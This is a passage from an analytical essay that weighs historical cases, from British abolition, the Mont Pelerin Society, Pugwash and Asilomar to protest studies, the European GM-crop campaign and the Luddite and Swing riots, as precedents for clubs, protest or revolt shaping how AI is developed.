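The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain gave up slavery because its sugar colonies were in decline and businessmen had come to believe in free markets. Seymour Drescher and others showed in the 1970s that the colonies were still profitable when Parliament acted. Williams's point about free-market beliefs has held up better, according to *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (Wyman-McCarthy, 2023). But a belief in free labour can't explain why so much changed between 1787 and 1788.

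A gradual change in moral feeling can't explain that either. A play of 1696 had shown Londoners the sufferings of an enslaved prince, and most of the lords Sharp spoke to privately in 1779 said they abhorred the trade. Wyman-McCarthy writes that most Britons of the time sensed that it was wrong, yet few did anything about it. These feelings probably made the committee's success possible, since it could hardly have persuaded a fifth of Manchester within months if people had approved of the trade. But for decades the feelings changed nothing by themselves. This counts against the third premise, because we would expect the same if cultural change only made it possible for organisers to succeed.

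The campaign's organisation explains the sudden attention of 1788 but not the years of defeat that followed. Revolt better explains why emancipation came in 1833, since ministers feared another, larger uprising. But earlier revolts, including a major one in Jamaica in 1760, had led to repression and no emancipation. The revolt of 1831 and the campaign made each other more effective, because by then the rebels had heard that people in Britain were on their side, and the British public was ready to treat an uprising as an argument against slavery.

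The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that abolition was not inevitable. He relies heavily on the historian Christopher Brown. In *Making Sense of Moral Change* and an earlier book, Brown traces the campaign to the American Revolution. Americans had accused Britain of tyranny, and many Britons wanted to show that they cared about liberty too. Evangelicals and Quakers also found that the cause served their own aims, such as making piety fashionable. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him, Brown thinks the circumstances were so unusual that abolitionism might easily never have taken off.

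In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, MacAskill says that enslaved people had resisted throughout history, whereas a successful campaign against slavery by people who benefited from it was new. He gives much of the credit to a small group of Quakers. *What We Owe the Past*, in the journal *Logos*, calls his understanding of history "strangely naive".

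MacAskill is probably right that abolition could have come much later. It is harder to credit the Quakers in particular, because cheap newspapers, mass petitions and factory towns were also new. Some abolition would have happened without the London committee. Pennsylvania had begun gradual emancipation in 1780, and France freed the slaves in its colonies in 1794, mainly because of the revolt in St. Domingue, though Napoleon reversed this in 1802. Brown's version also offers activists less hope than MacAskill's, because it gives weight to Britain's loss of an empire, which a club cannot bring about through its choice of tactics.

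Unlike the transition to AI, abolition concerned an old legal institution, which Parliament could end by changing the law. But the campaigners faced an argument that is also made about AI, that a rival would take over whatever Britain gave up. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied in 1792 that France was in no condition to do so, and that the slave-trading nations would never all agree to stop together. After 1807 Britain used its navy, the strongest in the world, to suppress other countries' slave trade. A country that stopped developing AI would have no comparable way to make its rivals stop.

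### Mont Pelerin and the crises of the 1970s

Hayek had already tried reaching the public directly. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) attacked economic planning, and an American book club distributed 600,000 copies of a condensed version, according to the Dallas Fed (1999). In Britain, where he lived, voters elected a Labour government in 1945 that began doing much of what he had warned against.

In April 1947 Friedrich Hayek brought 39 people, mostly academics, to a hotel on Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland. They included the economist Milton Friedman and the philosopher Karl Popper. An American foundation paid for the Americans' travel, and Swiss businessmen covered much of the remaining cost. The group became the Mont Pelerin Society, which backed no party and made no appeal to the public. It held regular meetings where believers in free markets, who were isolated in their own universities, could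 argue with one another.

The Mont Pelerin Society's ideas reached politicians through other organisations. Antony Fisher, a British businessman who had read *The Road to Serfdom* in *Reader's Digest*, told Hayek he was thinking of going into politics. Hayek advised him to supply ideas to intellectuals instead. Fisher made a fortune from chicken farming and in 1955 founded the Institute of Economic Affairs, which published short pamphlets for journalists, teachers and students. Some of Margaret Thatcher's closest allies learned from the institute. After she became prime minister in 1979, her government abolished controls on moving money abroad, cut the top rate of income tax from 83% to 60% and later sold off state industries. Of the 76 economic advisers to Ronald Reagan's 1980 campaign, 22 were members of the society.

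Much of the shift to these policies would have happened without the society, although its admirers and its enemies both tend to credit it with them. In its first 25 years it changed little in either country. Then the price of oil quadrupled in 1973–1974, and in 1975 British prices rose by about 24%. Unemployment was rising too, which governments had not expected alongside high inflation. Politicians outside the society changed course. Britain's Labour government cut spending and set targets for the money supply in 1976. In the United States, President Carter, a Democrat, freed airlines from price controls and appointed a central banker who fought inflation with very high interest rates.

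But the crisis did not determine which policies followed. France suffered the same oil shocks, and in 1981 its voters chose a government that nationalised banks and large companies, although it turned to austerity within two years. Friedman wrote in 1982 that what people do in a crisis depends on "the ideas that are lying around". Gramsci, writing in prison, had similarly argued that a crisis can't give an opposition the organisation it lacks. The crises of the 1970s probably determined that economic policy would change and roughly when, while the club had more influence over the new policies. The club's contribution is most plausible for privatisation, which was not needed to fight inflation. Friedman's reputation also benefited from his correct warning in 1967 that governments could not keep unemployment low for long by accepting more inflation.

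### Scientists who met about a technology

Meetings that scientists have held about their own inventions are a closer precedent for AI than slavery or economic policy, because they concerned technology. In July 1957, 22 scientists from ten countries met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia, to discuss nuclear weapons. They were responding to a manifesto by Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein, and the industrialist Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War came as individuals, talked in private and then briefed their governments. The meetings became a regular series.

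The Pugwash scientists' public warnings about radiation helped to create the nuclear taboo. They also worked on the details of treaties. In 1962 some of them proposed sealed, automatic stations that would detect underground tests. The American and Soviet governments took up the idea but could not agree on how many inspections to allow, so the test ban treaty of 1963 left underground tests legal.

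The Pugwash scientists probably had more effect on missile defence. From 1964 American participants argued that a shield against missiles would only push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet officials found this absurd at first, and in 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that defensive weapons were moral. By 1972 his government had changed its mind, and the two countries signed a treaty limiting such defences to two sites each. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives Pugwash and similar groups part of the credit, because they persuaded Soviet scientists who had influence with the government. But agreement was also possible because the shields of the time were expensive and unreliable, and each side could check by satellite that the other wasn't building a large one. Pugwash achieved much less on the weapons themselves, which both governments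 valued.

The other famous meeting was about recombinant DNA, genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists publicly asked researchers everywhere to hold off on certain experiments of this kind, and as far as anyone knows, they all did.

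In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions that depended on the estimated risk. Mild experiments needed only ordinary laboratory care, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria weakened so they would die outside. They postponed a few experiments. The National Institutes of Health, which funded much American biology, turned these precautions into rules for its grant holders in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

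Asilomar did steer a technology a little. It delayed some research by months and changed how scientists carried out the rest. Agreement was possible because the field was small, most researchers depended on a few public funders, and the precautions were a small burden compared with a ban. Lawyers at the meeting also warned researchers that they could be sued after an accident, and many researchers feared that politicians would impose stricter rules if scientists did nothing. Almost no industry existed to object, since Genentech, the first major company in the field, was founded the following year. Leading AI developers are already rival companies with billions of dollars at stake, so an agreement is probably no longer possible on such easy terms.

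### What clubs need, and whom they answer to

The clubs that succeeded had a proposal ready when an opportunity arose, and patrons or members who would keep paying while nothing happened. The abolitionists needed twenty years to end the slave trade, and Hayek's friends needed more than thirty to see their policies in government. The scientists at Asilomar needed only months, but they were mostly regulating themselves. A crisis helped when a club needed agreement from people who would lose by its proposal. But a club can't choose when a crisis happens, and the crisis may equally well favour a rival's proposal.

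These conditions are not enough. After 1945 the world federalists wanted a world government to control nuclear weapons. They had a clear plan and famous supporters, including Einstein, and everyone had seen the danger at Hiroshima. They failed because the plan required the most powerful governments to give up their power. The British planters also stood to lose a great deal, but Parliament could outvote them and compensate them.

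Clubs have a better record than cultural change alone, partly because they made use of it. The abolitionists turned existing unease about slavery into petitions and commissioned poems and images to spread that unease. An artist who hopes to influence AI might achieve more by working with such a group than by waiting for public attitudes to change.

Clubs are usually criticised for answering to nobody. Voters could remove Thatcher, for example, but not the Mont Pelerin Society. The scientists at Asilomar judged risks that their neighbours would share, and the organisers kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings off the agenda. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, objected to being left out and suspended some of the research at Harvard and MIT for several months. Clubs can also be badly wrong. Shaw and Webb, who had insisted on peaceful change by consent,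 praised Stalin's Soviet Union in the 1930s. And whoever takes power can use a programme that others have prepared. In Chile, economists trained in Chicago had drafted a plan for free markets before the coup of 1973, and the military dictatorship carried it out.

Members of clubs can reply that they only persuade, and that elected politicians decide. This defence works well for the abolitionists, who argued in public and whose petitions were signed by more people than could vote in parliamentary elections. It is weaker for the Fabians, who were pleased that the Liberals had not noticed what they were doing, and for anyone who advises an AI company or a minister in private. A club can meet part of the objection by being open about its aims and its money, as the London committee was in 1788 when it printed a list of its subscribers.

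## Organised protest and direct action

Clubs do best with people who are willing to listen, while protesters try to influence people who aren't, or who have heard the argument but would lose too much by accepting it.

### How protest is supposed to work

One aim of protest is to raise an issue's salience, or how much people think about it. American civil rights organisers often marched in the morning so that film could reach New York in time for the evening news. They chose Selma for their voting rights campaign partly because it was close to television stations in Montgomery. The share of Americans who called civil rights the country's most important problem rose from about 5% in December 1962 to 48% in mid-1963, then fell almost as fast. Because salience can fade this quickly, raising it helps most when someone already has a bill ready.

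Protesters can also use strikes, boycotts or blockades to make it more expensive for an opponent to carry on. They can target a supplier or retailer, which may have less reason to resist than the main opponent.

A large crowd may also show politicians how strongly people oppose a policy, in a way that polls don't. Telling a pollster that you oppose a policy takes almost no effort, but someone who gives up a Saturday to march against it probably cares enough for it to affect their vote.

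Finally, protests recruit. People who meet at a rally may form a local group, raise money and knock on doors for years.

If a protest works mainly by signalling information to politicians, its effect should fade as they learn the same thing from polls and elections, but the effect should last if the protest mainly recruits activists.

### Campaigns to overthrow governments

The best-known statistics on protest cover campaigns to remove a government, end a foreign occupation or secede. Stephan and Chenoweth's *Why Civil Resistance Works* compared 323 such campaigns between 1900 and 2006. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. A campaign counted as a success if it had a discernible effect and reached its goal within two years of ending.

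Stephan and Chenoweth think nonviolent campaigns do better because more people are willing to join them and because attacks on unarmed crowds tend to turn the public against the government. When governments responded with violence, nonviolent campaigns were more than six times more likely to succeed than violent ones. Soldiers and police should also be less willing to fight unarmed people, but the evidence for this is weaker. Security forces defected in 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns and 32% of the successful violent ones, but nonviolence had no significant effect on defections in the statistical analysis.

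The difference in success rates may overstate the advantage of nonviolence. Stephan and Chenoweth admit that their list probably leaves out nonviolent campaigns that governments crushed at the start. People may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest looks hopeless, in which case the violent campaigns faced tougher opponents.

Chenoweth later noticed that no government in the data had survived once 3.5% of the population took part in a single peak event. This "3.5% rule" spread widely among American activists in 2025, and an organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) called it "kind of a golden rule". In the United States, 3.5% would be about 12 million people protesting at once.

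The 3.5% rule is less of a guarantee than many activists think. Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, stresses that it describes past movements and that most successful nonviolent movements never reached the threshold. Bahrain's uprising of 2011–2014 passed the threshold but still failed, with more than 6% of the population joining its peak event. Direct Action Everywhere, an animal rights group that had relied on the rule, also cites a 1962 revolt in Brunei that failed with 4% participation.

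A huge crowd may be as much a result of success as a cause of it. In Granovetter's model, cautious people join only after many others have, so numbers may peak when the government is already falling. In the past, such a crowd usually reflected years of organising and wide public sympathy. According to Commons Library, an online collection for activists, Chenoweth warns that nobody knows whether the rule will hold once movements aim for the number, especially if they skip that groundwork.

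Stephan and Chenoweth also left out reform movements such as the American civil rights movement. People who want a law on AI are not trying to overthrow the state, so neither the 53% nor the 3.5% is an estimate of their chances.

Even against dictatorships, protest has worked better in some periods than in others. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from over 65% in the 1990s to 34% after 2010. In *Only a Moment in Time?*, Dahl, Gleditsch and colleagues (2026) tested whether mass mobilisation made dictatorships more likely to become democracies between 1900 and 2019. They found that it did from the early 1980s to the mid-2010s, but found no detectable effect before or after. Changes in the movements, in where they arose or in how harshly governments responded did not explain the pattern. The researchers suspect that the international environment and the incentives of ruling elites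 matter more, and protesters have little control over either.

### Rain on the day

It is hard to tell whether a protest changed policy or whether a shift in public mood caused both the protest and the policy change. Researchers can use rainfall to help separate these explanations, because rain keeps people at home whatever their politics.

On April 15, 2009, the day American tax returns were due, the conservative Tea Party movement held rallies in more than 500 places, drawing 440,000 to 810,000 people in total. In *Do Political Protests Matter?*, Madestam, Shoag and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that had the same chance of rain but stayed dry. For every extra 0.1% of the population that protested (700 people in a district of 700,000), the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 elections was 1.9 percentage points higher. Members of Congress from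 districts with larger rallies also voted more conservatively. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with rainfall on other dates from 1980 to 2008, and none produced as large an effect.

The result suggests that the protests worked more by recruiting people than by signalling public opinion. Rain doesn't change what voters believe, so politicians should have learned little from a small crowd on a wet day. The effect on how members of Congress voted also did not fade. Many organisers of local Tea Party groups had first met at rallies or other protests. But rain may have made the rallies duller as well as smaller, and a major party was ready to benefit from the movement's work.

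Protest may also change culture years later. The first Earth Day, on April 22, 1970, brought millions of Americans to demonstrations and classes about the environment. Hungerman and Moorthy (2023), in *Every Day Is Earth Day*, found that places with unusually bad weather that day had weaker support for the environment 10 to 20 years later, particularly among people who had been of school age. Those places also had more carbon monoxide in the air and a higher risk of congenital abnormalities in babies born over the following decades. Because neighbouring counties have similar weather on any given day, the study has fewer independent comparisons than counties. If the finding is right, some seemingly spontaneous shifts in attitudes are delayed effects of organised events.

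Most protests probably achieve much less. Gethin and Pons studied 14 waves of American protest from 2017 to 2022, on subjects such as guns, immigration and the environment, in *The Limited Effects of U.S. Protests* (2024). The protests generated a lot of online activity but had minimal effects on opinions, voting intentions or laws. The exception was the wave that followed the police killing of George Floyd in 2020, which raised support for the Democratic Party and led to more legislative activity on racial issues. Gethin and Pons infer that protests that break rules work better than orderly ones. One case is weak evidence for this, because those protests were also unusually large and followed a killing that millions had watched on video.

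These studies are compatible if a few protests have large effects and the rest have almost none. The Tea Party rallies launched a movement, whereas many later marches gathered people who had already taken sides. A study of only the weeks around a protest would also miss a long-term effect like Earth Day's.

### Unpopular protesters

Direct action often annoys the public, and moderate campaigners fear that it will discredit them. A movement's most confrontational members can help or harm its moderates, which is known as the radical flank effect. In 2022 the sociologist Brent Simpson and colleagues tested this effect in two online experiments with almost 2,800 people, who read about a moderate group and a more radical one in the animal rights or climate movement. Participants supported the moderate group more when the radical group used extreme tactics such as destroying property, because the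 moderates then seemed more reasonable. Extreme demands alone did not have this effect.

Social Change Lab looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. It surveyed the same people before and after a week in November 2022 when the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate group, rose from about 50% to 53%, and it rose more among people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil. But the survey had no comparison group, and a United Nations climate conference was in the news that week.

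Its case for Insulate Britain, described earlier, has a similar weakness. Between the first blockades in September 2021 and the government's promise of more money for insulation, Russia invaded Ukraine and British energy bills roughly doubled. This gave ministers a strong reason to insulate homes even without the protests. The blockades probably drew attention to insulation, but their effect on policy is much less certain.

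Violence is riskier than disruption. Gethin and Pons found that protests generally caused no political backlash unless they turned violent.

### How Europe stopped approving GM crops

The European campaign against genetically modified (GM) crops is one of the closest precedents for restraining AI, because campaigners restrained a profitable technology without a disaster to cite. Scientists alter the genes of these crops, for example so that they survive a weedkiller. Worldwide sales of GM seed grew from about $75 million in 1995 to $2.3 billion in 1999, and three companies, including Monsanto, held about half of the market.

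Activists in Germany and Britain had questioned genetic modification since the 1980s, when most people had barely heard of it. Then a series of trigger events (highly publicised shocks that draw people into a cause) gave them an audience. In March 1996, after years of assurances that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". The same year, American ships brought GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not easily avoid it. In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. Although neither mad cow disease nor Dolly involved GM crops, the disease had destroyed trust in food regulators, and the sheep made people uneasy about what scientists were doing to nature. Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM food rose from 46% to 65% in France, from 51%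 to 81% in Greece and from 33% to 51% in Britain.

The campaign needed few people. Charlie Harrison, who studied it in 2023 for lessons about AI, found no march that drew tens of thousands of people. Small groups blocked ships, and some protesters dressed as superheroes took over Monsanto's headquarters. Others destroyed test fields, often in secret, because they cared more about making trials expensive than about publicity. In a later round of this conflict, extra security for one British wheat trial cost £180,000. The number of field trials in Europe fell from 264 in 1997 to 56 in 2002.

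Friends of the Earth pressed supermarkets to drop GM ingredients. Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, did so in March 1998, and other major chains had followed by the spring of 1999. The chains lost little by this, because GM soya was only slightly cheaper and offered shoppers no other benefit. Competition, which usually makes restraint harder, helped the campaign because a chain that kept GM ingredients could lose customers to one that had dropped them.

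Governments were also acting against GM crops. From 1997 several countries banned GM crops that the European Union had approved. Green parties had joined the governments of France and Germany. In June 1999 five countries said they would block new approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing GM products, and the halt lasted until 2004. In 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on about 0.1 million hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the United States.

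The campaign changed European farming more than European diets. Europe still imports large amounts of GM soya to feed animals, and shops do not have to label the meat as GM-fed. The campaign's success also does not mean that it was right, since scientists broadly agree that the GM foods on sale are as safe to eat as other food.

### Why the United States went the other way

American campaigners had fewer ways to influence policy than European ones. In 1992 the Food and Drug Administration decided that most GM foods needed no special approval or label. To reverse that decision, opponents had to win over a federal agency or Congress, whereas in Europe they could start with a single sympathetic government. No Green party was in power in the United States, and by 1999 about half of America's soya fields were GM, so many farmers wanted to keep the technology. Biotechnology companies spent over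 $140 million on lobbying in the United States between 1998 and 2003. But they also fought in Europe, where Monsanto lost despite spending $5 million on one advertising campaign.

The United States also had a food scare in 2000, when StarLink, a GM maize approved only for animal feed, turned up in taco shells. Shops recalled hundreds of products and the maker withdrew StarLink, but other GM crops stayed on the market. A trigger event was evidently not enough without a strong movement and governments ready to act.

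People often explain the difference by saying that Europeans care more about traditional food, and culture did matter. Opposition to genetically modified food was high in several European countries before the trigger events, especially in the five that blocked approvals in 1999. The name "Frankenfood" would probably not have caught on if people had seen nothing special about nature.

Food culture probably made Europeans easier to mobilise against GM crops and influenced which governments moved first, but it had not stopped the crops before campaigners gave shops and ministers a reason to act. Food culture changes slowly, yet opposition in France, Greece and Britain rose by 18 to 30 percentage points in three years. Spain, which is at least as proud of its cooking as Britain, became Europe's main grower of GM maize. Americans had not always been relaxed about new risks, since their regulators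 were stricter than Europe's on various hazards from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. People were also more willing to accept genetic engineering in medicine, where they could see a benefit to themselves.

The campaign against GM soya would be hard to repeat against AI, because shoppers lost almost nothing when GM soya disappeared, while people who use AI every day would notice if it did.

### Balloons and reactors

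Opponents have also stopped experiments in geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate. Harvard's SCoPEx project was meant to study how reflective particles high in the atmosphere might cool the Earth. In 2021 the researchers planned to test their balloon over northern Sweden without releasing any particles. That February the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and Swedish environmental groups sent a letter demanding that they cancel the flight. About a month later the project's advisory committee recommended a halt, and Harvard ended the project in 2024. The timing suggests that the letter had a large influence.

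The evidence is weaker for SPICE, a British project that planned in 2011 to pump water up a hose to a balloon. More than 50 organisations eventually signed a letter against it. But the researchers had postponed the test just before the letter came out, partly because they expected opposition. Their lead scientist blamed the final cancellation on a conflict of interest over a patent.

Both were small university projects, and universities are sensitive to embarrassment. Make Sunsets, an American company, has since released tiny amounts of sulphur from balloons and sold credits for the cooling. Protest may work less well on a company with investors than on a university project with an advisory committee.

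The German movement against nuclear power faced much larger interests and took decades. It grew in the 1970s and helped create the Green party, which joined the government in 1998 and agreed on a slow phase-out. In 2010 Chancellor Angela Merkel's government let the reactors run longer, which was expected to bring energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. In March 2011 a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan. Large protests broke out in Germany, where the Greens were threatening Merkel's party in state elections, and she reversed the extension. The last reactors closed in April 2023, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made energy scarce.

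Merkel changed her mind about nuclear power in 2011 because of the Fukushima disaster. But France kept its reactors after the same disaster, so Germany's long-standing anti-nuclear movement and its Green party probably mattered too. One drawback of the phase-out was that Germany burned more coal than it would have with the reactors running.

### Putting numbers on protest

Harrison estimated how many percentage points protest added to the probability of the outcome in these and other cases.

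| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Stronger British climate policy, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx | 30–60 |
| European halt to GM approvals | 30–50 |
| Reagan's move towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE | 10–30 |
| Germany's nuclear phase-out | 10–30 |
| First national bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer | 5–25 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
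| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |

For example, the GM estimate would fit a halt that had a 30% chance without protests and a 60 to 80% chance with them.

These are rough judgments. Harrison spent 70 to 80 hours on GM crops and surveyed six historians, but spent only a few hours on each of the other cases. He disclosed that he had taken part in AI protests. His set of cases, like Maas's list of abandoned technologies, leaves out the failures.

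Harrison first defined the effect of protests as 100% minus the probability that the outcome would have occurred without them. A reader found a mistake in this definition, which assumes that the protests made the outcome certain. If a ban had a 40% chance without protests and a 50% chance with them, and it then happened, the formula would credit the protests with 60 percentage points, although they added only 10. Harrison accepted the objection and redefined the effect as the difference between the probabilities with and without protests.

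Some of the estimates still look generous. The highest is for British climate policy, which Harrison credits largely to blockades by the group Extinction Rebellion. But ministers had asked their advisers about a net-zero target in October 2018, six months before the largest blockades. The protests may have brought the target forward by a year or more, rather than causing it.

The Kazakh case began with the poet Olzhas Suleimenov, who was due to read his verse on live television in February 1989 and instead called for a protest against Soviet nuclear tests in Kazakhstan. His fame as a poet gave him an audience, but he used it to make a demand and build an organisation. The movement he led forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 tests planned for that year, and the test site closed in 1991. Harrison's low estimate concerns Kazakhstan's later decision to give up the nuclear weapons it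 had inherited, a decision in which American money and diplomacy played a large part.

### Is AI too valuable to stop?

Mikhail Samin, who campaigns for AI safety, objected that none of these technologies had seemed uniquely important to national competitiveness or had defenders willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying. He thought AI was more like the railways. He said politicians might treat it like CFCs if scientists agreed that it could kill everyone, but loud protesters could hinder this by making claims that officials knew to be false.

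Harrison replied that what mattered was how much companies actually spent on lobbying, and that the makers of GM crops had probably spent more than AI companies were spending in 2023. German energy companies had billions at stake and still lost. Some Swedish politicians had considered nuclear weapons vital to their country's security, and Reagan's advisers had resisted arms control for similar reasons. He also asked why, if officials were so good at telling scientists from loud activists, they had restricted GM crops. But he agreed that AI might be more strategically important than any of his cases.

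His comparison of lobbying is out of date. Investors valued OpenAI at about $30 billion when he made it and at $500 billion by late 2025. His point about officials is stronger, since European governments did restrict GM crops against most scientific advice.

Samin's point about competition is harder to answer. Germany could close its reactors and Europe could do without GM maize whatever other countries did, and the result was more expensive electricity or a slightly smaller harvest. Sweden gave up a bomb that many of its leaders had come to think would make the country less safe. A government that believes AI will decide which country is richest and best armed would expect to lose much more by stopping alone. Harrison thought in 2023 that protesters were unlikely to win a pause soon, mainly because they lacked the allies in government that the GM campaigners had. He expected them to achieve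 more by drawing attention to the risks, which would help people already arguing for regulation from the inside. He also advised them to ally with artists, who had their own dispute with the AI companies over jobs and the use of their work.

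## Revolt and machine breaking in industrial Britain

The cases of cultural change, protest and revolt so far involved different technologies and opponents, which makes it hard to tell which route works best. Industrial Britain allows a fairer comparison because all three were responses to the same transition. Between 1811 and 1850, some British workers broke machines and burned farms, others formed unions, petitioned Parliament or demanded the vote, and writers published novels and poems about the factories.

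### What the Luddites wanted

In March 1811 framework knitters near Nottingham began to smash the frames on which they and their neighbours made stockings. The Luddites, as people soon called them, signed threatening letters with the name of a mythical leader, Ned Ludd. They wanted employers to restore the old rates of pay, charge less rent for the frames, stop hiring people who had not served an apprenticeship, and stop selling shoddy stockings cut from wide pieces of cloth. They did not object to the stocking frame itself, which was more than two hundred years old and gave them their living, and they often spared the frames of employers who paid properly.

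Griffin, in *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, argues that machine breakers tended to oppose the effects of machinery on workers rather than innovation itself. That fits the knitters better than the croppers of Yorkshire, who joined the rising in early 1812. Croppers finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with heavy hand shears. The shearing frame did the same work with far fewer men, and the croppers wanted it gone. In Lancashire, crowds attacked mills that used steam-powered looms.

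The Luddites usually struck at night, with blackened faces and large hammers. History Today's *Yorkshire's Luddites* describes two attacks near Huddersfield on February 22, 1812, in which one group raided the premises while another kept watch. In April they failed to break into a defended mill at Rawfolds, and two of them died of their wounds. A few weeks later, Luddites shot and killed a mill owner, William Horsfall.

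Parliament had already made frame breaking punishable by death, despite a speech against the bill by the poet Lord Byron, who had seen the knitters' poverty near his home. The government also sent about 13,000 troops, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. By 1812 Wellington commanded several times as many men against Napoleon in Spain. History Revealed's *Your guide to the Luddite movement* repeats a popular claim that more soldiers faced the Luddites, but this holds only for the small army Wellington first took to Portugal in 1808. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 Luddites, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The main wave of attacks had ended by then, partly because of the repression and partly because trade had improved, but a few attacks followed until 1816.

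Machine breaking failed to protect the croppers or, in the end, the handloom weavers. In 1817 the croppers reported that the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire had risen from about 100 to more than 1,400 in eleven years, and that a third of croppers had no work. The number of power looms in Britain rose from about 2,400 in 1813 to about 100,000 twenty years later.

The knitters won higher pay from some employers in 1812, but the gains did not last. They had also sought help from Parliament, where a bill to regulate their trade passed the Commons but failed in the Lords. Most stocking-making did not move to steam power until the second half of the nineteenth century, largely because hand labour was cheap. The knitters kept their old machines for another generation and were among the poorest workers in England. This suggests that delaying a technology may do little for people whose main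 problem is weak bargaining power.

In *The machine breakers*, Hobsbawm warned against judging all such movements by these defeats. He thought the labour movements of the eighteenth century were "neither negligible nor wholly unsuccessful", and that breaking an employer's property was a way to bargain when unions were weak or illegal. Cloth workers in the West of England, for example, kept out some machines for decades, partly by rioting. But Yorkshire adopted the machines sooner and took much of the trade, helped by its cheap coal. This is the competition Dafoe described, here between two regions of one country. Some owners also moved to escape attack. After Luddites wrecked John Heathcoat's lace factory in Loughborough in 1816, he continued his business in Devon.

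Machine breaking seems to have had more effect in France, where crowds attacked machines in 1789 as the old regime collapsed. French manufacturers could not count on the state to protect them, and fear of the crowd discouraged many from mechanising. The British state never lost control of its army, so British manufacturers had less to fear.

### Captain Swing

Farm labourers in southern and eastern England had a simpler grievance. In winter, when farms had little other work, they earned up to half of their income by threshing, or beating grain loose with a hand tool called a flail. A horse-driven threshing machine let each worker thresh about five times as much, and women and boys could help run it.

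In August 1830 labourers in Kent began destroying threshing machines. The riots spread along the roads as people saw or heard of others rioting, much as threshold models would predict. Farmers received threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", and rioters burned haystacks and demanded higher wages. *Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) counts more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties by 1832. In the second half of 1830 alone, rioters attacked 514 machines. The government sent in the army, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The authorities eventually hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia.

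Poor harvests, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France have all been used to explain the riots. To find out how much the machines mattered, Caprettini and Voth searched nearly 119,000 issues of regional newspapers for advertisements mentioning threshing machines, and added machines listed in official farming surveys. The probability of a riot was 26.1% in parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% in the others.

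That comparison could understate or overstate how much the machines contributed to the riots. Farmers who feared their labourers may have avoided buying machines, or something else about a parish may have encouraged both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil much as the researchers who studied the Tea Party rallies used rain. Wheat, the only grain that early machines could thresh at a profit, was harder to grow on Britain's heavy clay, so farmers there grew less of it. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with none, for reasons unrelated to how angry the labourers were. They also had about half as many riots. Before 1830, when few farms had machines, soil made no difference to unrest.

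This is good evidence that the machines helped to cause the riots, but the size of the effect is much less certain. The soil method implies that each extra machine led to more than six riots, while the simple comparison gives about 0.4. At the higher rate, the roughly 600 machines in the data would have caused more riots than took place. The soil estimate is probably too high because each recorded machine represents many that nobody advertised. Of 320 parishes where rioters attacked a threshing machine, only 36 had an advertisement mentioning one.

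The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns as in the rest, probably because labourers there could leave for a job in town. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed the commons, on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. People who lose their jobs to AI may also be less likely to revolt if they can find other work or have another source of income.

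### Did the riots slow the machines?

Many farmers stopped using their threshing machines in the winter of 1830. Some Norfolk magistrates publicly advised them to stop, and the home secretary rebuked magistrates for giving such advice. Hobsbawm thought the machines never returned on the old scale, and called the labourers' campaign the most effective machine breaking of all.

*Rage Against the Machines* (Voth and Caprettini, 2017), the working paper behind the published article, finds that a parish at the average distance from an attack on a machine, 32 kilometres, later adopted 42% more threshing and mowing machines than a parish where an attack had happened. It also had a third more inventors with patents. According to the abstract, adoption and patenting slowed "for decades".

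The claim is absent from the abstract of an early version of the paper, Caprettini and Voth (2016, revised January 2017). It appears in a revision of the working paper dated September 30, 2019, but by that December it was no longer in the conclusions of *Rage Against the Machines*. The 2020 article has no section on what happened to the machines afterwards. Caprettini and Voth may have cut the finding because the journal publishes only short articles, or because they or the referees had come to doubt it.

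The findings about what followed are open to doubt. The analysis does not use the soil method, so it shows only that places near the attacks later had fewer machines, perhaps because labour there was cheap and farmers had less need of them. The evidence on machines again comes from newspaper advertisements, and a farmer whose neighbour had lost a machine to a mob might well have bought one and kept quiet about it. The patents cover only 1832 to 1843, about one decade rather than "decades", and the analysis leaves out the areas around manufacturing centres, where inventors registered about three-quarters of all patents. The working paper's introduction also has the soil link backwards, with more wheat on heavy soil, though its tables have it right.

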